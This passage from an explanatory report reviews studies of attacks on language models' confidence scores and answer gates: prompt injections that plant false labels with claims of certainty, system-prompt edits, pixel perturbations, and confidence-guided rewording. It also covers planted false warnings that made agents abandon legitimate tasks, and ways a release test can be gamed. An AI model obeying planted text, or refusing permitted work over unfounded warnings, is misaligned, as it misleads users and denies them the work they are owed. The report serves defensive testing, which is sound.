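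Attacks also lowered the average confidence of larger models, by 4 to 5 points for Llama-3-70B and by about 5 to 7 for GPT-4o. This sometimes improved calibration, because the models had been overconfident. In one test of Llama-3-70B, the expected calibration error fell from 0.300 to 0.187, so a developer who monitored only that score would have mistaken the attack for an improvement. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the size of the effect could be quite different in models from late 2026.

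### Added text in the system prompt

An attacker may instead change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, so one edit can affect every user's questions. When Obadinma and Zhu applied their mix of word edits to the system prompt, confidence fell by 11.2 points on average for the direct and reasoning-first methods. In the worst case, Llama's reasoning-first confidence on StrategyQA fell from 92% to 52%. The same edits to a worked example in the prompt lowered average confidence by 9.0 points.

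They also added strings of text optimised to lower confidence on many questions at once. This text lowered average confidence by at most 29.5 points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of a 30% drop. That maximum came from one of 24 combinations of model, question set and way of asking. In 21 of them, the drop was below 10 points.

| Text added to the system prompt | Average drop, Llama-3-8B | Average drop, GPT-3.5 |
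|---|---|---|
| Random words about confidence | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Optimised words | 10.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Optimised sentences that read naturally | 3.4 points | 6.7 points |

Llama was more vulnerable to adversarial text made of disjointed words, and GPT-3.5 to text written in natural sentences. Neither kind worked reliably across models, so an attacker would have to test it on the product they were targeting.

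The other headline figure, that attacks changed up to 100% of initially correct answers, needs even more caution. One of the 100% results comes from adding typos to TruthfulQA questions when Llama reasoned before answering. The published percentages imply that Llama had answered only seven of those 200 questions correctly before the attack. Guessing among the four options would have given about 50 correct answers, so something in the setup may have lowered its accuracy. Across all the tests on questions, synonyms changed 22% of the initially correct answers and the mix of edits changed 42%.

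Adding random words changed 45% of Llama's correct answers on average, compared with 56% for the optimised words. For GPT-3.5, the figures were only 6% and 7%. Most of the changes to Llama's answers may therefore come from its general sensitivity to extra text rather than from the design of the attack.

### Why the defences failed

Obadinma and Zhu tested several defences against the natural-sounding sentences, mostly on Llama. Two of them alter the prompt before the model answers. One has another model paraphrase it, and the other, SmoothLLM, makes several copies with scrambled characters and combines the results.

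Paraphrasing sometimes distorted confidence more than the attack did. On MedMCQA, with direct questions, the added sentences alone lowered average confidence by less than a point, but after paraphrasing it was 34.5 points below its original level. On StrategyQA, paraphrasing raised average confidence by 24.8 points without any attack. SmoothLLM usually caused smaller shifts, but it changed the reported confidence on 72% to 100% of ordinary prompts, depending on the question set and how the question was asked.

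Both defences assume that small changes in wording will disrupt the attack but leave the model's normal behaviour intact. That assumption suits reported confidence poorly, because reported confidence is sensitive to wording even without an attack. If the medical company used such a defence, it would have to fit its recalibration and run its release test with the defence switched on.

The researchers also tried two filters that block suspicious prompts. The first blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. When set to block no ordinary prompts, it caught fewer than half of the prompts that had lowered Llama's confidence in eight of nine tests. The second, from a toolkit called LLM-Guard, blocks gibberish. It caught every such prompt in one test and none in five, and in one case it blocked 12% of ordinary prompts. The researchers chose natural-sounding sentences because they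 are hard for these filters to catch. The disjointed words may be easier to catch.

### Can a prompt raise confidence in a wrong answer?

Attacks that raise confidence are more dangerous to an answer gate than attacks that lower it, because they let errors through. Obadinma and Zhu did not optimise any attacks to raise confidence. They argue that such attacks can have less effect because the models are already highly confident and often right. That is true on average, but these attacks matter to a gate when they change the confidence of answers below its threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the medical assistant withholds 300 drafts, of which 150 are wrong.

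A simpler test in the same study shows that confidence can rise. The researchers added a short statement of a confidence level, such as 25%, to each question and recorded the average confidence the models then reported.

| Confidence stated in the prompt | Llama-3-8B, direct | Llama-3-8B, reasoning first | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 89% | 95% | 92% |
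| 0% | 22% | 89% | 69% | 94% |
| 25% | 33% | 83% | 32% | 73% |
| 50% | 52% | 73% | 53% | 77% |
| 75% | 75% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| 100% | 98% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

When asked directly, both models mostly repeated the number they were given. When they reasoned before answering, the lower numbers had less effect, but the effect of the 100% statement did not weaken.

GPT-3.5's reported confidence averaged 100%, so it must have reported full confidence in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Llama's averaged 98% with direct questions, and the published rates of changed answers imply that at least half of those answers were wrong. A gate that used these reports would have let nearly all the errors through. Recalibration fitted on ordinary prompts would not fix this, because it would treat every answer as one of the model's most certain.

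The statement had less effect on GPT-3.5 when it was in the system prompt than when it followed the question. With direct questions, a statement of 25% confidence left the model's average confidence at 92% in the first case and 32% in the second. A developer might therefore protect the gate by removing remarks about confidence before it asks the model for a number, though the researchers didn't test this.

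The clearest evidence that an attack can raise confidence in wrong answers without changing them comes from models that read images. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, slightly changed the pixels of a picture while keeping the model's reply identical, character for character. They tested four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions about pictures. For each model and question set, they used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly.

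Before the attack, confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones reasonably well. The median AUROC of seven confidence measures was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set, where 0.5 is chance. The attack lowered confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones. The median fell to 0.09 or lower for every model and question set, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. A gate built on one of these measures let through up to 85% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

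This version of the attack requires knowing which answers are right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried a more realistic version that relied only on the model's own confidence, lowering confidence where it was high and raising it where it was low. This attack doesn't require knowing the correct answers, yet it reduced AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46 on the two measures tested, which is worse than chance.

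The attacker still needs control of the image and access to the model's internals. Anyone can get that access by downloading an open-weight model, but normally not when a developer offers the model only as an online service. The altered images also failed to work on other models, and strong JPEG compression reduced the range over which the attack could move confidence by between a quarter and two-thirds. Text is harder to manipulate this way because an attacker can't change a word imperceptibly, as they can a pixel.

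### Shifts without an attacker

A user could shift a model's reported confidence by accident. If a nurse mentions being completely sure of a dose, a model that copies stated numbers or certainty might report higher confidence in its own answer. Obadinma and Zhu tested bare statements, not conversations like this, but the models repeated the numbers in those statements, so developers have good reason to check whether the same thing happens in conversation.

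*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 ways of measuring uncertainty on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, using trivia and school mathematics. Adding one or two random typos to a question had little effect on how well most of the methods ranked right answers above wrong ones. This result is compatible with Obadinma and Zhu's, because random typos are a much milder test than typos that software selects to lower confidence.

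Bakman and colleagues also placed three earlier questions and answers, of the same kind or a different kind, before each new question, and most methods worked about as well as before. But nobody in those exchanges disputed an answer or claimed to be an expert, as real users do. That difference could matter, because the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 endorsed users' doubts.

The medical company could measure such effects by repeating part of its release test with a small addition in each version: the nurse doubts the draft, insists on a wrong dose, or claims to be a specialist. It should then compare confidence on right and wrong drafts separately. Losing confidence only in wrong drafts would be a useful response to criticism, but a model that lost confidence in all of them would just be yielding to the nurse, whether or not the draft was right.

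### Do other signals hold up better?

Obadinma and Zhu aimed attacks at the confidence that Llama-3-8B states. The attacks lowered directly stated confidence by as much as 23 points, but changed confidence calculated from the probabilities of the answer options by at most about 6. Token probabilities therefore seemed steadier, but these tests don't show how much attacks aimed at them would change them.

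Attacks aimed at token probabilities can defeat them too. In 2021, Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv published an attack on image classifiers that left every prediction unchanged but lowered confidence in correct predictions and raised it in incorrect ones. According to Khanmohammadi and colleagues, this attack defeated ordinary probability scores, groups of models that vote, and a network built to abstain. Their own attack, on language models that accept images, also defeated token probabilities and classifiers that use the model's activations.

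Training an activation classifier to resist the attack made it perform worse on normal images. For one model and question set, the version with the lightest protection had an AUROC of 0.865 on normal images and 0.061 under attack. The most robust version reached 0.385 under attack, still worse than guessing, but only 0.629 on normal images. The researchers trained only the classifier, not the model, so a defence that retrains both might work better.

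The results were less uniform for answers that ran to dozens of words. Under attack, the activation classifiers still ranked these answers better than chance for two of the four models, but token probabilities failed for all four.

Uncertainty measures based on agreement among repeated answers may be more robust. Bakman and colleagues added a prompt that encouraged the models to answer with confidence. This made many uncertainty measures worse, especially those based on token probabilities in GPT-4o-mini, but measures based on agreement degraded less, possibly because the prompt changes the tone of each answer more than its content. For example, a model that invents a different drug dose each time it is asked may still do so, but in a more assertive tone.

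The experiment measured ranking, so it doesn't show whether confidence in wrong answers rose past any threshold. It also used a general prompt, and an attack designed to make a model repeat the same wrong answer would be a harder test of agreement. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack methods of this kind.

Repeated sampling offers less protection if the tester only averages the model's stated confidence. In Obadinma and Zhu's tests, Llama's averaged confidence fell by 11.5 points, compared with 6 points when it reasoned first and gave a single answer. To benefit from agreement between samples, a developer has to compare the answers themselves.

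Mathematical guarantees are another approach. Emde and colleagues' *Certified Calibration* (2023) works towards a bound on how much an attack can worsen calibration. Such a bound would be valuable but not enough for an answer gate, since even the flat version of the medical assistant was perfectly calibrated. A gate needs a guarantee that right answers will keep higher confidence scores than wrong ones under attack. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested their confidence measures against a mathematical condition that would have ensured this, and none met it.

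### When confidence helps the attacker

An attacker can also use reported confidence to change the model's answer, because it shows whether an altered question has made the model less sure. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, tested this on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive, sorting news stories by topic, and answering StrategyQA questions. They replaced a few words with synonyms and used the model's reported confidence as feedback.

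The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. The baseline is the most successful of three earlier methods, none of which uses reported confidence.

| Model | Task | Best earlier method | Guided by reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Film reviews | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | News topics | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | StrategyQA | 29.7% | 45.7% |
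| Mistral-7B | Film reviews | 16.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B | News topics | 26.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 31.0% | 39.3% |

Reported confidence helped the attacks in every case, though by very different amounts. It also reduced the number of queries they needed. A successful attack on Llama's film review judgements took 26 queries on average, compared with 83 for the strongest earlier method on that task.

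Some of these successes may overstate the problem. The researchers required each altered text to stay close in meaning to the original, but one of their examples replaces an admiring adverb in a film review with a less flattering one, which might also change how a human reader judges the review.

The reported confidence was useful to the attacks even though it was coarse and only moderately reliable. The models chose from just five levels, from "Lowest" to "Highest", so replacing exact percentages with a few broad labels would not be a dependable defence. On StrategyQA, where the attacks on both models succeeded most often, confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.65. The models were also right only about 60% of the time on these true-or-false questions, so many of their answers were probably easy to overturn.

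Formento and colleagues conclude that asking models to report their confidence may conflict with making them robust. If the medical company's assistant reports its confidence, a nurse can use the difference between 76% and 99% to decide whether to check a dose, but an attacker can also use it to find a wording that makes the assistant fail.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues' work on images gives a rough idea of how much hiding the reported confidence would help. They had a second model judge the first model's answers and gave the attacker increasing access to the second model. The figures are averages over twelve pairs of models.

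| Attacker's access to the second model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| No access; the attack targets only the first model | 0.571 |
| Sees whether it accepts or rejects an answer | 0.601 |
| Sees its confidence score | 0.480 |
| Has full access to its internals | 0.287 |

An attacker who saw only the decision to answer or abstain had no clear advantage over one with no access, but an attacker who saw the confidence score pushed the ranking slightly below chance. A developer can therefore gain some protection by showing users only an answer or "I don't know" and keeping the score private, although the second model wasn't very accurate even without an attack.

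The confidence score is hard to keep private if the gate relies on stated confidence, because anyone who can prompt the assistant can ask for it. A score from an activation classifier or a separate checking model is easier to conceal. The company could also limit how many near-identical questions one account can send, since the attacks guided by confidence needed an average of 11 to 43 queries per success. It could still share the scores with auditors of its release test under a confidentiality agreement.

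## Does a confidence threshold still work on hostile input?

An answer gate can still work when an attack shifts a model's confidence, as long as wrong answers stay below the threshold and right ones stay above it. If planted text lowered the medical assistant's confidence in a correct draft from 95% to 88%, a gate set at 75% would still show the draft. Testing a gate on hostile input therefore requires counting the wrong answers that pass it and the right answers that it blocks.

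Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, counted the wrong answers that pass a confidence threshold. They studied programs that use a model to sort text into categories. For example, a program sends a news article to the model, receives a probability for each allowed topic, and files the article under the most probable one. Anyone who can write part of the article can plant text that names a false topic. If the model then returns that topic, the answer is hijacked.

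Yao and colleagues tested three general language models (gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash) and two decision models (Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev 1.14), which choose among given options instead of writing text. The two tasks were sorting news into four topics and judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. If the probability of the chosen label fell below a cutoff, the gate raised an alarm and sent the text to a person. They set the cutoff on separate, normal texts so that about 5% of normal answers would trigger the alarm.

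This gate uses label probabilities, and none of the systems stated its confidence in words, so the results don't directly show how a gate on stated confidence would perform. But there is little reason to expect one to do better, because the models Obadinma and Zhu tested reported almost full confidence when a prompt merely mentioned that figure.

### Good ranking, poor blocking

Hijacked answers usually had lower confidence than normal ones. Across fifteen planted texts, the chance that a randomly chosen hijacked answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen normal one (the AUROC) was 0.92 or 0.93 on all five systems. But on the three language models, the gate missed between 36% and 73% of the hijacks when the planted text simply presented the false topic as verified.

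An invented example shows how both results can be true. The table sorts 100 answers of each kind by confidence, from lowest to highest. The gate's cutoff is 70%.

| | Below 70% | 70–90% | 90–99% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Normal answers | 5 | 5 | 20 | 70 |
| Hijacked by a false label | 40 | 45 | 10 | 5 |
| Hijacked by a false label and a claim of certainty | 0 | 10 | 70 | 20 |

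Most normal answers are in the last column and most answers hijacked by a false label are in the first two, so confidence separates the two groups well. The AUROC is 0.90, counting answers in the same column as ties. But the gate is allowed to stop at most 5% of normal answers, so it can flag only answers in the first column, and 60 of the 100 hijacked answers pass. A cutoff of 99% would catch 95 of the 100, but it would also send 30% of normal answers to a person.

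When the planted text also includes a claim of certainty, the confidence threshold catches none of the hijacked answers. The AUROC is still 0.72 because most of them score slightly lower in confidence than a typical normal answer.

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in detectors that estimate whether a text is an attack, rather than whether an answer is right. On 47,611 examples, four detectors had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.90. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless texts, they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks. Recalibrating two of the detectors made their probabilities more accurate but didn't change their ranking of the texts, so it couldn't help them catch more attacks at the same false alarm rate.

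Lan and colleagues also let three of the detectors pass doubtful texts to a slower reviewing model. To miss at most 1% of attacks, the detectors had to pass on more than 91% of all texts, and the combined system still blocked over 40% of the harmless ones. Attacks made up 88% of the examples, so the share passed on could differ greatly in ordinary traffic.

### When the planted text claims certainty

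Yao and colleagues then added one sentence to the planted text, claiming that the false label was certain and asking for full probability. The attacker needs to know or guess that a gate reads confidence, but doesn't need to know the cutoff or send the model a single query. These are the results for news, with 500 normal articles for setting the cutoff and 400 others for testing:

| System | False label: hijacked | Of those, passed the gate | With claim of certainty: hijacked | Of those, passed the gate |
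|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 65% | 36% | 100% | 95% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30% | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 2 of 2 | 75% | 77% |
| Jev 1.14 | 10% | 68% | 16% | 59% |

The extra sentence increased both the number of hijacked articles and the confidence of the hijacked answers. On gpt-6-luna, the share of attacked articles that received the attacker's label without raising an alarm rose from 23% to 95%. An earlier run with fewer articles gave similar results for the three language models, with 99% to 100% of the hijacks passing.

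A stricter gate did little to stop this attack. Yao and colleagues doubled the share of normal answers the gate could flag, from 5% to 10%, but it still missed 86% to 100% of these hijacks on the language models. At that setting, Qwen3.8-Flash's cutoff was 0.90, and 96% of the hijacks passed.

On film reviews, 98% to 100% of the language models' hijacked answers passed the confidence threshold when the text claimed certainty. For two of the three models, the AUROC was 0.51, so confidence no longer distinguished these answers from normal ones much better than chance.

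The decision models resisted these simple texts better, but they did not resist an attacker who could query them. Yao and colleagues searched combinations of handwritten phrases to find the most effective text against each system. The best texts hijacked 95% of articles on Microsoft-Decision-1 and 78% on Jev. The attacker's label passed without an alarm on 83% of articles on Microsoft-Decision-1 and 45% on Jev.

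These were English classification tasks with two or four labels, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a medical assistant that writes open-ended answers. But the assistant faces a similar risk if it reads documents that outsiders can edit, because someone could plant a false dose along with a claim that the dose is certain.

### How the calibration sample changes the result

For the plain false label, gpt-6-luna's gate missed 67% of hijacks in the smaller run and 36% in the larger one. The two runs also used different test articles, so Yao and colleagues kept the test articles fixed and repeatedly drew new sets of normal articles for choosing the cutoff. The table shows the range that contained 95% of gpt-6-luna's results.

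| Normal articles used to set the cutoff | Cutoff | Hijacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52–0.86 | 22–95% |
| 100 | 0.65–0.84 | 24–64% |
| 300 | 0.71–0.80 | 28–46% |
| All 500 | 0.75 | 36% |

With 100 articles, the fifth least confident answer determines the cutoff, so a few unusual articles can move it far. A developer who tested a gate after one small calibration might conclude that it stopped three-quarters of hijacks or only a third, depending on the articles. A larger sample makes the estimate steadier but doesn't make the gate stronger. Every version of the gate on the three language models failed against the claim of certainty, whichever sample Yao and colleagues used.

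### Second opinions, warnings and rules

Yao and colleagues found that getting a second answer almost never revealed a hijack either. When a second language model classified the same article, it chose the attacker's label in 99% to 100% of the cases where the claim of certainty had hijacked the first model. The first model also chose the attacker's label every time it was asked again with a reworded question and the options in a different order. Both answers were based on the same planted text, so their agreement was no evidence that they were right.

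Jev worked better as a second opinion because this text rarely fooled it. When the gate also raised an alarm whenever Jev disagreed with the model, it missed only 11% of the hijacks on Kimi-K3 and 12% on Qwen3.8-Flash. The combination didn't work for gpt-6-luna because Jev disagreed with it on 6% of normal articles, so disagreement alone exceeded the 5% limit on alarms. An attacker who wrote text to fool both systems might do better, because the search found text that hijacked Jev on most articles.

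The other two defences changed the prompt. The first briefly warned the model that the article was untrusted and told it not to follow instructions in it. The second put markers around the article and explicitly told the model to treat everything between them as data to classify, and not to follow or trust any instruction or claim about the topic there. The table shows how often text that claimed certainty still hijacked the answer before any gate was applied.

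| System | No defence | Brief warning | Rules after the question | Rules in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 100% | 99% | 33% | 3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 100% | 100% | Not tested | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 99% | Not tested | 2% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 76% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Jev 1.14 | 15% | 9% | 3% | Not tested |

The warning protected Microsoft-Decision-1 completely but barely helped the language models. The rules were much more effective, and accuracy on normal articles changed by at most one point.

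Yao and colleagues compared placements of the rules only on gpt-6-luna, where placement made a large difference. With the same wording, 33% of articles were still hijacked when the rules followed the question, and 3% when they were in the system prompt. The difference was even larger for text that imitated the markers to look like part of the developer's prompt, which hijacked 89% of articles with the rules after the question and 4% with the rules in the system prompt.

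Most of the improvement came from preventing hijacks. The gate also caught a larger share of the remaining hijacks, but on gpt-6-luna it still missed 72% of them with the rules after the question, compared with 95% without a defence. If the medical company can adopt only one of these defences, it should put clear rules in the system prompt rather than refine the threshold. But Yao and colleagues tested only one set of rules, on news only, and wrote just three texts to defeat them. They also didn't test the rules without the markers, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

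### When an attack also blocks good answers

An attack can harm users even when no wrong answer gets through. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured harm both with and without wrong answers getting through, using a gate that accepts decisions with at least 80% confidence and sends the rest to a person. It tested twelve kinds of attack, including reworded text, irrelevant background, false arguments and direct commands.

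They began with questions that each model had answered correctly and confidently. When they asked Jev these questions again without an attack, 99.4% of its answers still passed the gate, and none was wrong. This result is partly due to how they chose the questions, but it gives a clear baseline for the attacks. They searched for effective attacks on Jev 1.13, then tried the same texts on other models.

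| Model | Answers that passed | Wrong, of those that passed | Wrong answers passed, of all attacked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 58.7% | 23.5% | 13.8% |
| Decider-4B | 78.5% | 42.5% | 33.3% |
| Kev-4B | 51.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

Kev-4B's confidence threshold let few wrong answers through. But the attacks also made the model withhold almost half of its answers, all of which had been correct and confident before. An attacker could use this to overload the people who review doubtful cases. Decider-4B withheld fewer answers but let through far more wrong ones.

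Raising Jev's threshold to 0.99 cut the error rate among accepted answers from 23.5% to 7.9%, but only 37.7% of answers then passed. Filtering out commands probably won't solve the problem either, because false arguments containing no command made Jev give a wrong answer to 77.2% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 92.0% for direct commands.

In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems at a confidence threshold of 0.85 and found large differences between them. On four, they could get a wrong answer of their choosing past the threshold in 0.3% to 4.9% of the cases where the model had been confident before the attack. They succeeded in about one case in five on gpt-6-luna and Decider-4B, and in nearly nine out of ten on GLiNER2.5, a small classifier.

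Even the good results may overstate how well the gate works, because the attack search stopped once the model chose the wrong option and didn't try to raise the model's confidence further. Attacks that failed to produce the wrong option still pushed 66% to 91% of the attacked confident decisions below the threshold, where a person would have to review them.

### False warnings that stop legitimate work

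An attacker who wants a system to do nothing can exploit its caution. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested this on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as file stores and publishing systems. Xiao planted a false compliance warning in material the agent would read during a legitimate task. The official records showed no restriction, so the agent should have finished the work, checking first if necessary.

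Xiao ran 51 tasks with the ordinary prompt and again with an added instruction to put caution first, which told the agent to look for any sign of risk before a consequential action and to stop if it found one. The over-abstention rate below is the share of all tasks that the agent completed without the false warning but not with it.

| Model | Over-abstention, ordinary prompt | Over-abstention, cautious prompt | Tasks completed without a warning, ordinary → cautious |
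|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% → 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% → 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% → 96% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest model to stop under the ordinary prompt and the easiest under the cautious one. It completed 96% of the tasks that contained no warning under both prompts, so a developer who tested only normal tasks would have thought the cautious instruction had no downside.

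The agents may have responded more to alarming language than to the risk. Xiao described the same legal restriction either as an urgent warning or as plain facts, and the agent should have stopped in both cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped on all seven tasks with the warning and on none with the facts. Seven tasks is a small sample, and the difference disappeared for this model in a second set of tasks, which involved publishing. But if the pattern is real, a model can stop unnecessarily at false warnings and miss real dangers that are described plainly.

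*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes a physical version of the attack. An attacker with access to a robot's audio input adds a short false safety alert, which can be indistinguishable from the alerts the robot should obey. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, and succeeds if the robot stops working.

### Checking a warning against trusted records

To fix this, Xiao labeled each source by how much the agent should trust it and had the agent check warnings from untrusted sources. The agent should stop if an official record confirms the warning or the material contains the danger, and otherwise continue. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed despite a false warning.

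| Tasks | Model | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document analysis (15) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| Document analysis (15) | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Document analysis (15) | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Publishing (16) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| Publishing (16) | GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Publishing (16) | Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

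Checking undid most of the damage from the cautious prompt, except for GPT-5.4 on publishing tasks. But compared with the ordinary prompt, it clearly helped only DeepSeek-V4-Pro on document analysis. Two of the three models did slightly worse on publishing tasks, though the difference was only one or two of the 16 tasks.

The method also depends on the official records being genuine. When Xiao forged the trust label on a false warning but left the official records alone, the agents working on documents stopped on at most one more task than before. When Xiao altered the official records too, they stopped on 93% to 100% of tasks. Stopping was the right response to the altered records, but an attacker who can change the records can still halt the work.

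An agent that discounts warnings from untrusted sources might also ignore real ones. Xiao tested this with material that contained confidential data. In the publishing tasks, leaks fell from four in seven to one in seven for Gemini 3 Flash but rose from two to three for GPT-5.4. These samples are too small to show whether checking makes leaks more or less likely. Xiao also supplied the trust labels, whereas the medical company would have to build a system that assigns them correctly and stops outsiders from changing them.

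### A release test under attack

These experiments have a direct consequence for a release gate: a pass on clean questions is no evidence that the model will pass on hostile ones. Jev's gate let through no wrong answers on its clean baseline and a substantial number under attack. Gemini 3 Flash completed normal tasks equally well with two prompts that left it with very different resistance to false warnings. The medical company therefore needs a separate test, and could add this to its release rule:

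> Staff will attach hostile text to the documents for 1,000 new questions and run the product exactly as nurses will use it, with an answer threshold of 0.75. For each level of attacker access, the product must let through wrong answers on at most 2% of questions and block good answers on at most 10%, each with 95% confidence.

"Wrong answers passed" are questions on which nurses see a wrong answer only because of the attack. "Good answers blocked" are questions on which nurses would have seen a right answer but the attack leaves them with no answer. The percentages are only examples. With the exact bound used for clean questions, a 2% limit would allow at most 12 wrong answers passed in 1,000 questions.

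The company needs limits on both selective error rate and coverage because an attack that blocks answers can leave the selective error rate unchanged. The assistant normally shows 620 right answers and 80 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. If false warnings made it withhold 90% of each, it would show 62 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The selective error rate would still be 11.4%, but coverage would fall from 70% to 7%.

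The test should also include questions the assistant normally abstains on. Hu and colleagues counted only questions the model had answered correctly and confidently before the attack, which is a sensible way to measure damage to good answers. But the medical assistant normally withholds 150 wrong drafts per 1,000 questions, and an attack could push some of them over the threshold without changing their wording.

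Results should be reported separately for each level of attacker access, because the company may be able to prevent some kinds but not others. Yao and colleagues distinguish attackers who don't know about the gate, attackers who do, and attackers who can also query the model. Xiao's results suggest adding a fourth level for attackers who control trusted records.

| What the attacker can do | What the testers should try |
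|---|---|
| Write text that the assistant reads | False answers, false arguments and false warnings |
| Also knows that the gate reads confidence | Claims of certainty, and text meant to lower confidence |
| Can also query the assistant | A search for the most effective text, using only what the product shows its users |
| Can also change trusted records | Altered records that support a false answer or warning |

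When an attacker has altered the records an assistant relies on, testers should judge its answers against the true facts and also note whether it followed the altered records correctly. This separates model errors from failures to protect the records.

The number of attempts matters as much as the kind of access. On a sample of questions, Hu and colleagues' attacks changed 13.1% of Jev's correct answers with a single proposal and 43.2% after a full search. Success rates averaged 46.3% across the kinds of attack, but at least one kind worked on 91.5% of the questions. An attacker can choose whichever works, so the company should count a question as failed if any attempt at that level succeeds. It should also set the number of attempts before the test and publish that number.

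Testers have to check that the planted text doesn't change the correct answer. If the text says the patient has kidney disease, a lower dose might be right, and the assistant should get credit for changing its answer. Hu and colleagues discarded 28% of their candidate attacks after this check. For attacks that added new answer options, skipping the check would have raised the success rate from 8.3% to 38.4%.

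They also resent unmodified questions to see how often Jev's answers changed by chance, and found an error rate of 0.17%. Qwen3.8-Flash was less stable. When Yao and colleagues sent it the same attacked articles three times, it gave the same label all three times for 89% of them. The medical company should therefore repeat both the clean and the attacked questions before it blames a change on the attack.

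### Why passing the attacks gives no guarantee

On clean questions, a statistical bound works because the test questions are a random sample of the questions the product will face. An attacker doesn't choose text at random, so even if every planted text in the test fails, the result doesn't give the probability that a new one the attacker writes will fail too.

The results for Microsoft-Decision-1 show how badly a bound on the hijack rate could mislead. Without a defence, the plain false label hijacked 2 of 384 articles, for a 95% upper bound of about 1.6%. That bound is valid for new articles of the same kind with the same planted text. Adding one sentence to the text raised the hijack rate on the same articles to 75%, and the text found by the search hijacked 95% of another set. Testing the plain false label on a million articles would have tightened the bound without revealing either weakness.

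A search for the best attack is a harder test, but it has the same limit. Yao and colleagues searched 840 combinations, but an attacker can write texts outside that set. Birur and colleagues warn that a failed search doesn't prove that a decision is safe. The test can therefore show that a model is too weak to release, but a pass shows only that the model withstood the attacks the testers tried, with the effort they spent.

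The company can get a firmer guarantee by removing the attacker's access. In 12 of the 63 task pairs that Xiao considered, the system discarded the free text that would have carried the false warning, so the agent never saw it. Discarding free text protects only against text sent by that route, and it would make the assistant much less useful to nurses. For the most dangerous questions, such as doses for children, the company could still restrict the assistant to a database that its own pharmacists control.

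For everything else, the company has to keep testing. Birur and colleagues recommend repeating the attacks whenever the model changes or the interface the product uses to call it changes. When someone finds a new attack after release, the company should add it to the test and try it on the current model without waiting for the next version.

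## Can a model pass the gate without being more reliable?

A release gate can also fail without an outside attacker, because the developer trains the model and usually runs the test. The medical assistant narrowly failed its written rule. It made 80 errors in 700 answers, so the upper bound on its selective error rate was 13.6%, above the 12% limit. Each change in this table would improve a score without correcting any wrong drafts.

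| Change | Score that improves | Requirement that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the answer threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 | Selective error rate, from 11.4% to 5.0% | Minimum coverage of 60%, because coverage falls to 40% |
| Report 77% confidence in every draft | ECE, from 0.17 to 0 for the version with inflated confidence | Error limit at the product's threshold, because nurses would see every draft and 23% are wrong |
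| Add 300 easy questions to the test | Selective error rate, from 11.4% to 8.3% | Random sampling from nurses' real questions |
| Count 40 hedged wrong answers as abstentions | Selective error rate, from 11.4% to 6.1% | Grading instructions fixed before the test |

The easy questions might ask what common abbreviations mean. If the assistant answers all 300 and gets three wrong, it has made 83 errors in 1,000 answers in total. The upper bound on its error rate drops to just under 10%, so it passes.

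A weaker model can look stronger by answering fewer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first answers 0.05% of all questions incorrectly, and the second 8%. But the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

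Even honest changes to a test can change a model's score. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona et al., 2025) removed duplicates and errors from SimpleQA and scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at each stage. The model's F1 score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, ranged from 54.0% to 58.4%. Specifying acceptable ranges for numerical answers raised it by 1.9 points without changing the questions. A developer who saw the scores before choosing a version could pick the highest-scoring one and still give a respectable reason for the choice.

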